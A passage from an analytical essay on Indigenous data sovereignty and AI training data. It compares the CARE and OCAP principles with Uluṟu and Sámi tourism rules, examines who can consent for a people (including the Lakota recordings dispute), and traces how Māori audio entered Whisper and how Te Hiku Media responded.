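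Neglecting FAIR would hurt Indigenous peoples too. Carroll and colleagues describe large amounts of Indigenous data mislabelled in bigger collections, where the people concerned can neither find nor control them. They also warn that if researchers leave out Indigenous data because the rules seem uncertain, Indigenous peoples will disappear from whatever the researchers build. Their first recommendation is therefore to make Indigenous data FAIR. Mixed datasets would need machine-readable information about which parts are Indigenous and whom to approach for consent. This information would guide programs that collect files, much like the signs at Uluṟu guide visitors.

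### Does authority require holding the data?

In the 1990s, First Nations in Canada developed the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP), which later influenced CARE. Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself. Control covers how others collect and use the information, and access is the community's right to see it. Possession means physical control of the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce.

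The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which holds the OCAP trademark, has put this into practice. According to Carroll and colleagues, it set up a data centre that provides access to unpublished and record-level data from its own surveys, such as the First Nations Regional Health Survey. The centre can refuse researchers who want those records, much as a park can refuse a film crew. A shared institution like this can hold data for many nations, so possession does not require a server in every community.

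The Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga asks for less than possession in its 2018 principles. Decisions about storage should strengthen Māori control, and Māori data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. That keeps the data subject to New Zealand's courts, but a government department could still hold it. Maiam nayri Wingara, the Australian network, claims control over the whole data system, including infrastructure, and calls for data structures that are accountable to Indigenous peoples. Control over infrastructure can come close to possession, but an outside agency that was properly accountable to Indigenous peoples could satisfy the Australian principles.

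Unlike OCAP, CARE does not require Indigenous peoples to possess their data. Carroll and colleagues note that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data, and they want Indigenous peoples to take part in governing it there. If CARE had required possession, it would have offered little guidance on most existing records. But its broader scope has a drawback, because possession is the only element of OCAP that works without the cooperation of the person who wants the data.

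Possession restricts access only if nobody else has a copy, so it works well for unpublished survey records but does little for a song that a radio station put online in 2010.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives two definitions of Indigenous data sovereignty without choosing between them. One is a right to "own, control, access and possess" data, which nearly repeats the wording of OCAP. The other lists rights and interests at every stage of data use but doesn't mention possession. The Mechanism's practical advice is closer to the first, since it calls on states to support data repositories run by Indigenous peoples. The final published version also says that states and public and private bodies, including museums, archives and universities, should return Indigenous data they acquired earlier, which the May 2025 draft did not say. But returning a digital file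 normally means sending a copy, so a developer could still get the recording from the archive unless the archive deleted its own copy or agreed to refuse such requests.

### Attempts to make CARE operational

In 2021 Carroll and colleagues reported that no process existed for judging whether a research project met the CARE principles. Four efforts now address parts of that problem, but none is binding.

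The first is a maturity model, a set of criteria an organisation can use to judge its progress. The FAIR version took about eight years from first idea to finished recommendations, and the 2021 paper gave 2022 as the hoped-for date for a CARE version. Its developers later reported at SciDataCon, a research-data conference, that they had drafted criteria and indicators for an organisation's policies, practices, relationships and data infrastructure. By 2025 the alliance was referring communities and institutions to the model as an existing tool. It can help organisations improve, but AI companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

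The *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025) is a technical standard that deals with the problem of missing labels. It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards. Work began in June 2020, the board approved the text on 10 September 2025, and the institute published it that November as standard 2890-2025. The standard is active and, according to Local Contexts' *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples' data*, free to download. Stephanie Russo Carroll, the lead author of both CARE papers, led the process, according to the University of Arizona's *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*.

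The standard sets out what to record about the origin of Indigenous data and how to embed that record digitally, so that later users can connect the data with a people and a place. Its abstract mentions future benefit-sharing, "when appropriate". The Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* lists AI and machine learning among the fields where the standard could help. Under the standard, the speech company would receive each recording with information about whose language it was, which is roughly what the CARE sub-principle on future use requires.

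The standard is a "recommended practice", IEEE's category for advice rather than mandatory requirements. Someone also has to add the information to old files, and whoever copies a file has to keep it. Even a perfect record only identifies whose data it is, and a developer who knows that can still ignore those people and train on the recording.

The most official of the four is Expert Mechanism Advice No. 18, which the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples annexed to its study on the right to data. The UN issued the final version on 6 August 2025. The advice urges states, civil society and the private sector to implement CARE, and to treat it as a baseline where Indigenous peoples have no data rules of their own. It also calls on private companies that collect, hold or process Indigenous data to respect Indigenous governance of that data, explicitly including its use by generative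 AI. The final text is firmer than the draft in places. For example, the draft encouraged states and companies to invest in Indigenous-led AI, while the final text says they should.

Governments were more cautious. In October 2025 the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the study, adopted a resolution on Indigenous rights without a vote, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixtieth Regular Session after Adopting 35 Resolutions* (2025). The Council's *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025) takes note of the study and encourages states "to consider implementing" its advice. It also encourages states and companies to create spaces for Indigenous peoples to take part in developing AI if they choose, which is much less than a right to refuse the use of their recordings.

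The last of the four is *CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 statement in which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance calls CARE a minimum standard and asks users to follow a community's own data rules first wherever such rules exist. The alliance also wants people to apply CARE to data they collected earlier, which matters for AI because much of the recorded material in Indigenous languages is old.

### CARE and the Uluṟu rules on the six questions

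| Question | Media rules at Uluṟu | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A Board with an Aṉangu majority on the rules; public servants on most permits | "Indigenous Peoples and governing bodies", with none named |
| What keeps outsiders out? | Title to the land, permits and federal offences | Nothing of its own; the holder of the data must cooperate |
| On what terms? | One stated purpose, ten years, no passing on | Consent to collection and use; a record of limits on later uses |
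| Who controls portrayal? | The Media Office checks most pictures before use | Peoples determine how data represents them; no stigmatising data |
| Who is paid? | The park charges fixed daily fees, and the owners share in park revenue | Communities should benefit equitably; no amount |
| What follows a breach? | Requests, cautions, fines, loss of the permit | No penalty |

On paper, CARE sets a higher standard than the park does. A photographer with a permit for Uluṟu doesn't have to train anyone, publish a report on benefits or help build the community's own archive. CARE also gives peoples a right to see data about themselves, which a scheme for visitors' photography has little need for. It covers any data about any Indigenous people, while the park controls images of one place.

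CARE is much weaker on enforcement. Like the Sámi Parliament's tourism principles, it depends on outsiders choosing to follow it. Developers could adopt CARE in good faith and carry out most of it, but others can ignore it.

CARE's wording on portrayal also leaves a gap. It covers how peoples appear "within data", but a model trained on unobjectionable data could still portray them falsely or insultingly. Under the responsibility principle, the interpretation and use of data should respect a people's dignity. That might extend to a model's outputs, but CARE has no equivalent of sending a picture to the Media Office.

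### What CARE leaves open

Suppose the speech company sincerely accepts CARE. It offers the community $50,000 and free use of the recogniser, but the community wants a tenth of the revenue. CARE requires the benefit to be equitable and treats the community as the judge of benefits, so the company cannot declare its own offer fair. But no sub-principle sets an amount or a method for agreeing on one, and the company can still drop the project.

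CARE also leaves open who makes the decision. If a language council accepts the company's offer and a group of elders rejects it, CARE has no rule for whose answer counts.

Suppose the parties do agree, and two years later the company uses the recordings to build a synthetic voice. The company argues that the agreement's term "speech technology" covers this, and the community disagrees. A photographer at Uluṟu can appeal to a tribunal, but CARE provides no mediator, deadline or appeal, either for the community or for a company that is unfairly accused.

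CARE's supporters reply that principles are supposed to be general and that each people fills them in with its own rules. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance takes this position in its 2025 statement, which also suggests that communities without rules use CARE and the maturity model to write guidance for outsiders. The reply seems right about price and about who decides. If CARE had included a price list or a central board, it would have taken decisions away from the peoples whose authority it asserts. A price that suits a language with fifty speakers may also make no sense for one with a million.

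Some peoples have already made the principles more specific. In 2024 the Saami Council, an organisation that represents Sámi people across several countries, adopted the Sámi Ownership and Data Access principles, which build on CARE. According to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, their purpose is to let the Sámi control data they have been involved in producing. That scope is narrower than CARE's, which also covers data that others produced about a people, and a developer could more easily tell whether the Sámi principles apply.

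The reply works less well for penalties and disputes, because a people's own rules may not bind a company that never dealt with it. Even in New Zealand, results can be limited. Māori experts designed a data governance model for the country's public service, but Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori organisation that hosts it, told the UN study that its practical use remained limited, particularly in government. New Zealand also has a large government research database whose access protocol draws on Indigenous concepts and values. Carroll and colleagues cite it as consistent with both FAIR and CARE. Such a protocol is more likely to change what researchers do, because they need permission to access the data. Funders and journals could put similar pressure on academics by making CARE a condition of funding or publication, but an AI company that funds its own work needs neither.

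States could supply the penalties that CARE lacks. Advice No. 18 calls for specific laws to protect Indigenous data sovereignty, but its passage on holding AI producers and users to account refers to people who violate intellectual property rights. A company that copied recordings with the copyright owner's permission but without the people's consent would breach CARE, yet it might not violate any intellectual property right.

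Writing rules also takes people and money. The list of local rules in the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2025 statement covers Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States, the Sámi homeland and Asia. It has no entry for Africa or Latin America, though it refers readers to a longer list. A developer who wants recordings from a people with no written rules has only CARE's general wording as a guide and must still find out whom to ask.

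## Who can consent for a people

An AI developer that asks to use cultural material needs consent that nobody else with a fair claim can later overturn. No registry records who owns a language, as a land registry does for a house. Several tribal nations with separate governments speak Lakota, and speakers of North Sámi live in Norway, Sweden and Finland. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi, or Māori tribes, each with its own dialect and knowledge, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025).

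Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is a "very Pākehā" idea (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent). Shedlock said information about a family or tribe is collective because many people hold it at once. If that is right, no single holder can sign the information away, but that doesn't mean some other person or body can. CARE doesn't settle whose answer counts when a speaker says yes and a council says no.

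### Why a place makes it easier

Tourism mostly avoids this problem because land has identifiable owners. At Uluṟu, the owners decide through the park's Board, and its decisions apply only to that park. If the Board lets a film crew in, Aboriginal communities elsewhere can still turn the same crew away.

Tourism that sells a culture rather than a place has to address who can consent to the culture's use. Under the first principle of the Sámi Parliament in Finland's *Principles for Responsible and Ethically Sustainable Sámi Tourism* (2018), Sámi culture belongs collectively to the community and its members. The Parliament decides general policy on its use in tourism, as does the Skolt Sámi Village Committee for Skolt Sámi culture. The two bodies then settle the details with the communities, families or siidas (traditional local groupings of Sámi households) that a tourism product may affect.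 The Sámi live in four countries and share much of their heritage, so decisions about it "cannot be made in Finland alone". Questions that need a broader answer go to the Sámi Parliamentary Council, in which the three Sámi Parliaments cooperate with Sámi organisations from Russia.

When a dispute arises, the community, family or siida whose heritage is at issue discusses it first and brings in larger bodies if necessary.

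This chain is the most useful part of the tourism material for a developer because it lets different people decide different things. But it was written for a hotel that wants a singer, while a speech model for North Sámi would draw on heritage from several countries. The first principle also sets no deadline for an answer and has no rule for breaking a deadlock between a family and the Parliament.

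### A speaker who posts videos

A woman who films herself teaching her language and posts the videos online generally owns them under copyright law. She can license them to a developer without her people's consent, even if she retells a story that belongs to a particular family.

Copyright can also be used against a speaker. Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher and citizen of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, posted daily lessons on Facebook based on what his grandmother had taught him. According to *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024), he soon received a copyright infringement notice, although he says he used nothing made by the Lakota Language Consortium, the nonprofit he was in dispute with. People can copyright dictionaries and lessons but not a language, and a teacher may struggle to show that a post uses only the language and not someone else's copyrighted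 material.

Under CARE, the developer would need the woman's consent and, at least in principle, her people's. Posting the videos isn't consent to training. At the UN in July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus rejected the idea that clicking a box or accepting digital terms amounts to free, prior and informed consent, and called for decisions grounded in customary law and collective processes (*EMRIP19*, 2026).

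A council vote on every cooking video would be absurd, though. For everyday talk, the speaker's own consent should probably be enough, as long as it complies with any general policy her people have adopted. The family's story is different, because she never had the right to give it away alone.

Ten videos by one speaker hardly affect a language, but a developer who gathers videos from 5,000 speakers can build a product that represents the whole language. Even if each speaker properly agreed to the use of their videos, nobody will have agreed to the product as a whole. This seems the best argument for collective consent even where the content is trivial.

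### Recordings of people long dead

Under copyright law, the right to consent to the use of an old archive recording usually belongs to the collector, the collector's employer or heirs, or the archive. If the copyright has expired, nobody needs to consent. The speaker's descendants generally have no rights in the recording. Privacy law doesn't help them much either. The anthropologist Michael Brown notes in *Can Culture Be Copyrighted?* (1998) that privacy rights in the Anglo-American tradition end or weaken sharply at death.

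Under the CARE principles, the people concerned would decide, and some peoples have long claimed that right. In 1994 Vernon Masayesva, chairman of the Hopi Tribe in Arizona, wrote to museums asking them to close records on the Hopi, especially religious ones, to anyone without the tribe's written authorisation. An archive that holds Hopi records therefore at least knows whom to ask.

When living descendants consent to the use of their heritage, they seem to be exercising their own authority rather than consenting on behalf of the dead, who may have wanted something else. Brown cites research suggesting that Zuni leaders in the late nineteenth century may have had religious objects made specially for the Smithsonian Institution because they thought public appreciation of their religion would improve relations with outsiders. Descendants should probably take into account whatever the dead are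 known to have wanted.

Consulting just any Indigenous expert is not enough. The South Australian Museum received many requests from remote communities in Central Australia never to let an Aboriginal person look after its room of secret and sacred objects, because the communities did not want men from other groups to see the objects. An AI company that hired one Indigenous adviser to approve its data could be relying on someone whom other groups would not allow to see their material.

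People's views of old records also change. Around 1900 the missionary H. R. Voth photographed Hopi ceremonies, violating Hopi religious privacy, yet tribal elders have since used the pictures to reconstruct their own past, according to the Texas Observer's *Property Rights, Property Wrongs*. This gives archives a reason to keep such material and developers a reason to wait, since an archive can open a closed file later but can't remove a recording from a trained model. If nobody can establish whose recording it is, the safer default is to leave it out of the corpus.

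### The Lakota recordings

The fight between the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and the Lakota Language Consortium, though not about AI, shows what happens when a people later objects to something its individual speakers agreed to. Two non-Native people, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the consortium, which makes dictionaries, apps and schoolbooks. Ullrich began working in 2005 with Delores Taken Alive, Ray's grandmother and a fluent speaker. The tribe at first saw his work as help in reviving the language.

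After she died in 2020, her grandson asked for the recordings of her. He told Schafer that Ullrich said he couldn't share them without a grant. The tribe banned the consortium and its founders from its lands in May 2022, and in October 2024 the tribal council voted to sue for the recordings and anything made from them.

The Lakota Language Consortium replied to the tribe's complaint in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which its lawyers filed in the tribal court on 15 May. The motion gives only the consortium's side, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The lawyers quote a release that a speaker named Lyle Noisy Hawk signed in July 2007. In return for payment or something else of value, the release gave the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use" recordings of him, in all current or future formats and for any other lawful purpose. All ten releases attached to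 the complaint have the same wording. According to the complaint, the pay was up to $50 an hour.

If those releases are valid, copyright law would allow the consortium to license the recordings to an AI developer without asking the speakers' families or the tribe, unless its contracts with the tribe forbid it. In October 2022 it sent the tribe the recordings with a permanent, royalty-free licence to use them, but such a licence doesn't normally let the holder stop others from using them.

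Under CARE, the releases look much weaker. A speaker in 2007 could agree to a dictionary or a textbook with a fair idea of what that meant, but could hardly have had the same understanding of AI training. The people's consent is also missing, since the lawyers describe the recordings as "private transactions" in which the tribal government had no part and, in their view, should have had none.

It is less clear which government's consent would count. Nine tribes sent letters supporting Ray Taken Alive and his wife when the consortium tried to have their teaching licences revoked. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, also Lakota, did not; it had backed the consortium in the past, and the consortium works with three schools on its reservation. The Rosebud Sioux Tribe, a third Lakota nation, has its own historic preservation office that decides who may see its stories and oral narration. Most of the consortium's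 board members are Native, several of them Lakota, so the dispute is partly among Lakota people.

In *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, Taken Alive wants the Lakota and Dakota people to control the data, with elders leading, and would not let outside organisations pass it on as they please. A group of elders is a different body from an elected council, even if the two often agree.

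The lawsuit depends partly on how far a tribe's law can govern its members' dealings. Standing Rock's Cultural Resource Code of 2015 makes cultural resources found on tribal lands the tribe's property and bans buying or selling them on the reservation. Its definition may include intangible resources that represent the language, oral history and oral knowledge. The consortium's lawyers argue that under a broad reading, members would need the council's permission to sell a written version of a traditional story or to work on a film dubbed into Lakota. They ask the court to limit the code's application to intangible works to those the tribe itself made, bought or received as a gift.

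On the consortium's reading, a member can sell an outsider the right to use recordings in any way. On the reading the consortium's lawyers attribute to the tribe, a member can sell nothing without the council's consent. CARE would give both the speaker and the people a say, but neither reading does. The court may never have to choose between the readings, because most of the claims are for breach of contract, and the consortium says these were filed too late under the tribe's six-year limit.

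An American law student has proposed changing the law instead. *Speaking Authorship* notes that the consortium registered the copyrights in its name alone, and proposes that Congress presume a tribe is joint author of any material a non-Indigenous person makes to document or teach the tribe's language. This would help tribes with access and money, but probably less with AI, because American law normally lets each joint owner grant non-exclusive licences without the other's agreement. The consortium could still license the material to an AI developer against the tribe's wishes.

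### The case against group consent

The consortium's point about members matters beyond this lawsuit, since some codes and claims are that broad. Under an Aleut tribal code section on *Intellectual Property*, the tribe's property includes traditional knowledge, music, designs and narratives, and "any person" who uses them without the council's written permission risks civil penalties. Taken literally, that covers a member who publishes her grandmother's stories. In the 1990s a group of Apache tribes claimed exclusive control over all images, stories, symbols and ideas relating to the Apache, including those produced by Apache people.

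Secrecy can also protect leaders' authority over their own people. Brown reports Elizabeth Brandt's finding that Taos Pueblo, in New Mexico, kept religious knowledge from outsiders mainly so that it would not get back to Pueblo members who weren't entitled to it. This kept the religious hierarchy in place. A refusal to let an AI developer use such knowledge might therefore express the will of a whole people or only that of its leaders. *Brown Looks at Cultural Privacy* (Williams College, 2003) quotes Brown's warning about "new forms of silencing and surveillance" in the name of cultural protection.

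An elected body's consent is not always a safe substitute for the people's consent. Barnett (2026) reports that a tribal appeals court let the leaders of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation invest a fund of oil and gas money without consulting the members it was meant to benefit. Sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can't be sued without its consent, protected the leaders, and members did not hear of the ruling for four months. A council with that protection could presumably license a song archive without consulting its members.

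Elders of the same people can also disagree. In the dispute over a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, an anthropologist argued that the bridge would harm secret religious traditions of Ngarrindjeri women. Other respected Ngarrindjeri women elders called the claim a "fabrication". The bridge was built, and a judge later found that the traditions had not been fabricated.

The deepest objection is that cultures have no boundaries and so cannot have owners. Brown, whose *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003) is the best-known critique of cultural ownership, doubts that control over physical objects can extend to things that people easily digitise, break up and spread. Brown's 1998 essay borrows an example from the anthropologist Philippe Descola: the Greeks invented the syllogism, but nobody thinks software companies owe them for it. *The Possibilities and Perils of Heritage Management*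 (Brown 2014) adds that every culture must borrow, remix and adapt to stay alive. On this view, a council that licenses "the culture" is selling something that was never separate from neighbouring cultures.

Brown is not defending scraping, since the 2014 chapter opens by calling outsiders' unsanctioned appropriation of cultural assets unjust, especially when the outsiders are more powerful. Brown objects mainly to sweeping legal ownership and prefers flexible, case-by-case agreements. The Texas Observer's reviewer, Julie Ardery, found this naive. Ardery wrote that women and African Americans won the vote through law, not case-by-case compromise, and that companies seldom make concessions unless a lawsuit is possible.

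### Consent in layers

Much of the worry about silencing goes away if a people sets one rule for its members and another for companies that collect in bulk. A member could teach, sing, publish and sell her own work without asking, while an outside company that wanted thousands of recordings would need the people's permission as well as hers. Some tribes already have offices that could handle such requests. The Colorado River Indian Tribes' *Human and Cultural Research Code* (2020) set up a formal body to authorise research and protect cultural and intellectual property. The Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate's *Research Code* (2024), which covers data gathering on their reservation, protects both individual and collective rights, including copyright.

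The member still loses a buyer if the council refuses the company. That seems fair when her recordings would help build a model of the language her people share, but much harder to justify when she is selling a single song of her own.

The Sámi principles already work in layers when it comes to photography. A person in Sámi dress who doesn't work in tourism decides whether a visitor may take the picture, whereas photographs of a wedding or funeral need the community's permission. A similar scheme for training data might look like this:

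| Material | Whose yes | Sámi tourism equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A person's voice and everyday talk | The speaker, or the family after death | A portrait |
| A family's story or a ceremony | The family or community, plus the performer | A wedding or funeral |
| A large collection in one language | The people's representative body, plus the speakers | General policy of the Sámi Parliament |
| Heritage shared across borders | A joint body of the peoples concerned | Sámi Parliamentary Council |

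The layers matter most when someone refuses. Suppose an archive holds recordings from 40 families, and each family independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. If one refusal blocks the whole archive, the chance of approval is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5 percent. If each refusal removes only that family's recordings, the developer can expect to keep recordings from 36 families. Real families influence each other, so the first figure is too pessimistic, but the gap is large enough that the choice of rule matters more than the exact numbers.

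A group can also withhold its own customs without agreement across the whole people. According to the Sámi Parliament in Finland, some customs need not be exposed to outsiders at all, and the community, family or siida concerned decides which ones, taking the wider bodies' policies into account. Outsiders should treat disagreement like that at Hindmarsh Island as a reason to hold off. Waiting does a developer little harm, but the women whose account the judge later accepted could not have got their secret back once it was in a model.

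Representative bodies have an advantage over individual signatories because they last longer. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway told the United Nations panel that free, prior and informed consent must apply across the entire life of AI systems. A speaker who signed a release in 2007 may not be around when someone wants to make a synthetic voice from the recording, but a council probably will be. The council's members may be unpopular or wrong, so a careful developer would also seek the support of elders and speakers, and would agree to short terms so that a later council could reconsider.

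Cultures do borrow from one another, but a people can control its archive without stopping anyone from learning its language or being influenced by its songs. *The Ascension of Indigenous Cultural Property Law* also lists some disputes that are far from ordinary cultural exchange, such as the Navajo Nation's lawsuit against the clothing chain Urban Outfitters over "Navajo panties".

Requiring collective consent makes Indigenous authority over training data harder to exercise, but not impossible. For an archive with known speakers, getting consent takes a few dozen conversations and perhaps a year or two of waiting. For a corpus scraped from the whole web, the realistic choice is to exclude material that a people has marked as its own.

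If the Oglala Sioux Tribe licensed its recordings and Standing Rock refused to license its own, a developer could respect both decisions and still publicly release a model that speaks Lakota. Tourism has nothing quite like this, since visiting one reservation doesn't give tourists access to the next. Standing Rock's refusal would still protect its elders' voices and stories, but it couldn't keep the language out of AI, and it is hard to see why one Lakota nation should make that choice for the others.

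## How cultural material enters training data

AI developers get cultural material mainly from web scraping, digitised archives, openly licensed datasets, and deals with communities or whoever holds the recordings. Developers can usually collect material through the first three routes without contacting anyone, so they may never have to consider whose consent counts.

### Scraping: what Whisper learned from

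The best-documented case of scraping is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes training it on 680,000 hours of internet audio that came with transcripts. Māori critics objected to the inclusion of Māori audio, which Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, like most accounts of the dispute, puts at 1,381 hours.

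*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio in OpenAI's training data, all under translation and none under transcription. OpenAI's team used one program to guess the language of each recording and another to guess the language of its transcript. If the two matched, the pair became an example of transcription. If they didn't match, the team dropped the pair, unless the transcript was in English, in which case it became an example of translation into English. The 1,381 hours are therefore audio that software classified as Māori and that came with English text.

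The software made large mistakes. The chart shows 8,263 hours of Welsh translation data, more than for Spanish, French or Russian, but only 73 hours of transcribed Welsh. Radford and colleagues found that most of the "Welsh" was English speech with English captions. The chart also shows 1,614 hours of Latin, which is hard to believe. Some of the "Māori" could also be New Zealanders speaking English, perhaps with many Māori names, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. The data probably does include some Māori speech, since the best version of Whisper could transcribe a fair amount of it.

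It still made many mistakes. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words the system got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a system adds many words. Whisper scored 38.5 percent on Māori and 4.2 percent on English.

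The objection about permission holds whatever the exact number of hours. Whoever uploaded a recording had at most agreed to a platform's terms. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the popular global platforms require people to sign over certain rights in what they upload, which is one reason Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built its own platform. But an uploader's agreement with a video site is not an agreement with OpenAI, and it is even weaker evidence of what the people in the recording wanted.

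OpenAI's processing also separated the speech from its context. The team cut the audio into 30-second pieces, so if a storyteller began by saying that a story was only for certain listeners, that warning would have ended up in a different piece from most of the story. Many transcripts named the speaker, so early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly. The team stopped this by training the model a little more on transcripts without names. This was a sensible fix for a transcription tool, but it also removed one of the few traces of who had spoken.

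After training a first model, people at OpenAI ranked their data sources by size and error rate, inspected them by hand and removed the poor ones. They were looking for bad transcripts, but they could also have asked then whether any of the larger sources belonged to a Māori broadcaster, so the effort of checking does not fully explain why nobody asked. Still, authority over the recordings had already lapsed at the first step, when a program copied them.

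After OpenAI released Whisper, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media asked about its training data in a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Posting as mahelona in *Source of audio used to train Whisper*, he asked where the 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian had come from, and whether OpenAI had taken them from YouTube. Someone replied that only OpenAI knew. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment.

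In the discussion *Māori language governance & removal*, another user, mmitchell, proposed working with Māori on how developers may use their data, and retraining Whisper without Māori-language data. Someone replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model because no one else had the dataset, and suggested blocking the internal tag that tells Whisper to write in Māori. That would stop one copy of the model from producing Māori transcripts, but people with other copies could ignore the block, and whatever the model had learned from Māori speakers would remain in its weights. Mahelona added that his team wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, but didn't want the data itself.

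### Te Hiku Media's test

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology organisation in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs to five iwi. It had already built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, when OpenAI released Whisper. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) accepted in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* that a single model for many languages was a breakthrough. Their main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes in *8th February 2023*, were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make a model from that data and release it for anyone to use.

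They also tested how useful Whisper could be by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on their own Māori and New Zealand English recordings and comparing the result with the original. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a short summary of their post, reports a much lower word error rate for the fine-tuned version but gives no figures. The fine-tuned version also supplied punctuation and transcribed speech more exactly. Te Hiku Media nevertheless said it would not use such a model in its products.

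The reason was that fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so the new model would still have contained what Whisper had learned from the scraped audio. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku later wrote in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that data sovereignty obliges them to use data collected with proper permission. A Māori organisation that adopted Whisper would also have found it harder to object when others did the same.

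Because of the refusal, Te Hiku Media had to train its own model from scratch. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and its word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent. That 10 percent is not directly comparable with Whisper's 38.5 percent, because Whisper was tested on FLEURS, a public set of read sentences, while Te Hiku's model was tested on the organisation's own benchmark of real interviews and meetings.

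Duncan and colleagues ran Whisper, a Meta model and their own models on the same recordings, including a set from native speakers born before 1930. Te Hiku's model had 120 million weights, against 1.55 billion in the large version of Whisper. As Te Hiku's model improved on the older native speakers, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark, possibly because FLEURS has no speech of that kind. It also got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, and the team accepted that loss because its community most wanted the older speakers' sound.

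These comparisons have limits. Te Hiku designed the benchmark around the kind of Māori it works with, and acknowledges a bias towards the far north. It also keeps the benchmark private to protect its community's authority over it, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The best evidence that control matters is that language specialists held back a new version of Te Hiku's model that transcribed better overall but no longer understood a northern pronunciation. Speakers with this pronunciation say "hakamua" for the word written *whakamua* (forward), which the new version transcribed as "haka mua", a phrase that means nothing. The specialists held the model back until engineers had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of speech from many regions. OpenAI had no comparable group of Māori speakers with the power to stop Whisper's release.

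### Archives: from wax cylinders to bulk downloads

Archives differ from the open web because somebody looks after the material and usually knows something about where it came from. The recordings generally regarded as the first ethnographic ones made in the field date from 1890, when the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took a phonograph to Calais, Maine, and recorded Passamaquoddy people singing, telling stories and talking. The wax cylinders later passed from a Harvard museum to the Library of Congress, which has since made digital copies and worked with the tribe on how to describe and present the recordings.

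In 1890 the speakers agreed, at most, to let one man record them with a phonograph. Fewkes's institution then kept the recordings, and for most of a century the tribe had little say over these recordings of its own people. The Library restored some of the tribe's authority by consulting it, but a program that downloads an audio file may not collect the page that states the tribe's terms. Outsiders can't tell whether any speech model has been trained on the cylinders, because most large developers keep their training data private.

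An archive can set terms before it hands over any material, as RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, did in an arrangement with Te Hiku Media. According to RNZ, nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the taonga (treasures, here the archived material) in any form that the parties haven't agreed to. The arrangement also includes a review of how well the transcription tools handle dialects and names no longer in use. It resembles the Uluṟu permit, which has a stated purpose and bans passing pictures on. The arrangement works because RNZ holds the recordings and Te Hiku Media, which receives them, is accountable to Māori tribes.

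Written archives can lose information even when the people using them are careful. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, October 2026) describes software that searches research documents for Indigenous knowledge. The project used 417 documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, from open-access journals and government repositories. Inuit partners helped write the list of topics the software looks for, and the project had ethics approval and a research licence from an institute in Nunavut, which is much more consultation than scraping involves.

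Before the analysis, the team removed the acknowledgements from every document, together with tables, figures and reference lists. Researchers often use acknowledgements to name the elders and communities whose knowledge they are reporting. The Inuit partners had made attribution a priority, for example crediting an elder who coined a new word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect. The team kept file names and page numbers, so a person could still find the names, but a program that reads only the processed text could not. The project has also put its datasets online, where another developer could collect them without talking to the Inuit partners.

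The people who shared knowledge with the original researchers between 1990 and 2023 had agreed to studies of wildlife or contaminated food. They lost authority over that knowledge when a journal or repository published the results without limits on reuse, years before anyone thought of training AI on them. Azin and colleagues also report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which bans unauthorised data mining, once had to demand that AI repositories delete data extracted from its material. The ban did not prevent the copying, but it gave the project clear grounds to complain.

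### Openly licensed datasets

An open licence gives everyone permission in advance. For Māori, the best-known example is FLEURS, which developers widely use to test speech models. Professional translators put 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia into 101 languages for a translation test called FLoRes-101, and speakers then read translations of 2,009 of those sentences aloud for FLEURS. University of Waikato researchers looking for data to train a Māori language model noted that the licences let anyone reuse FLEURS with credit, and FLoRes on condition that adapted versions carry the same licence.

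Translators and readers agreed to take part, but a translator who accepts a job can't consent for the language community. In practice, nobody can take back an open licence from people who already have copies. The language community lost its collective authority at the commissioning stage, when the makers chose the sentences and the licence.

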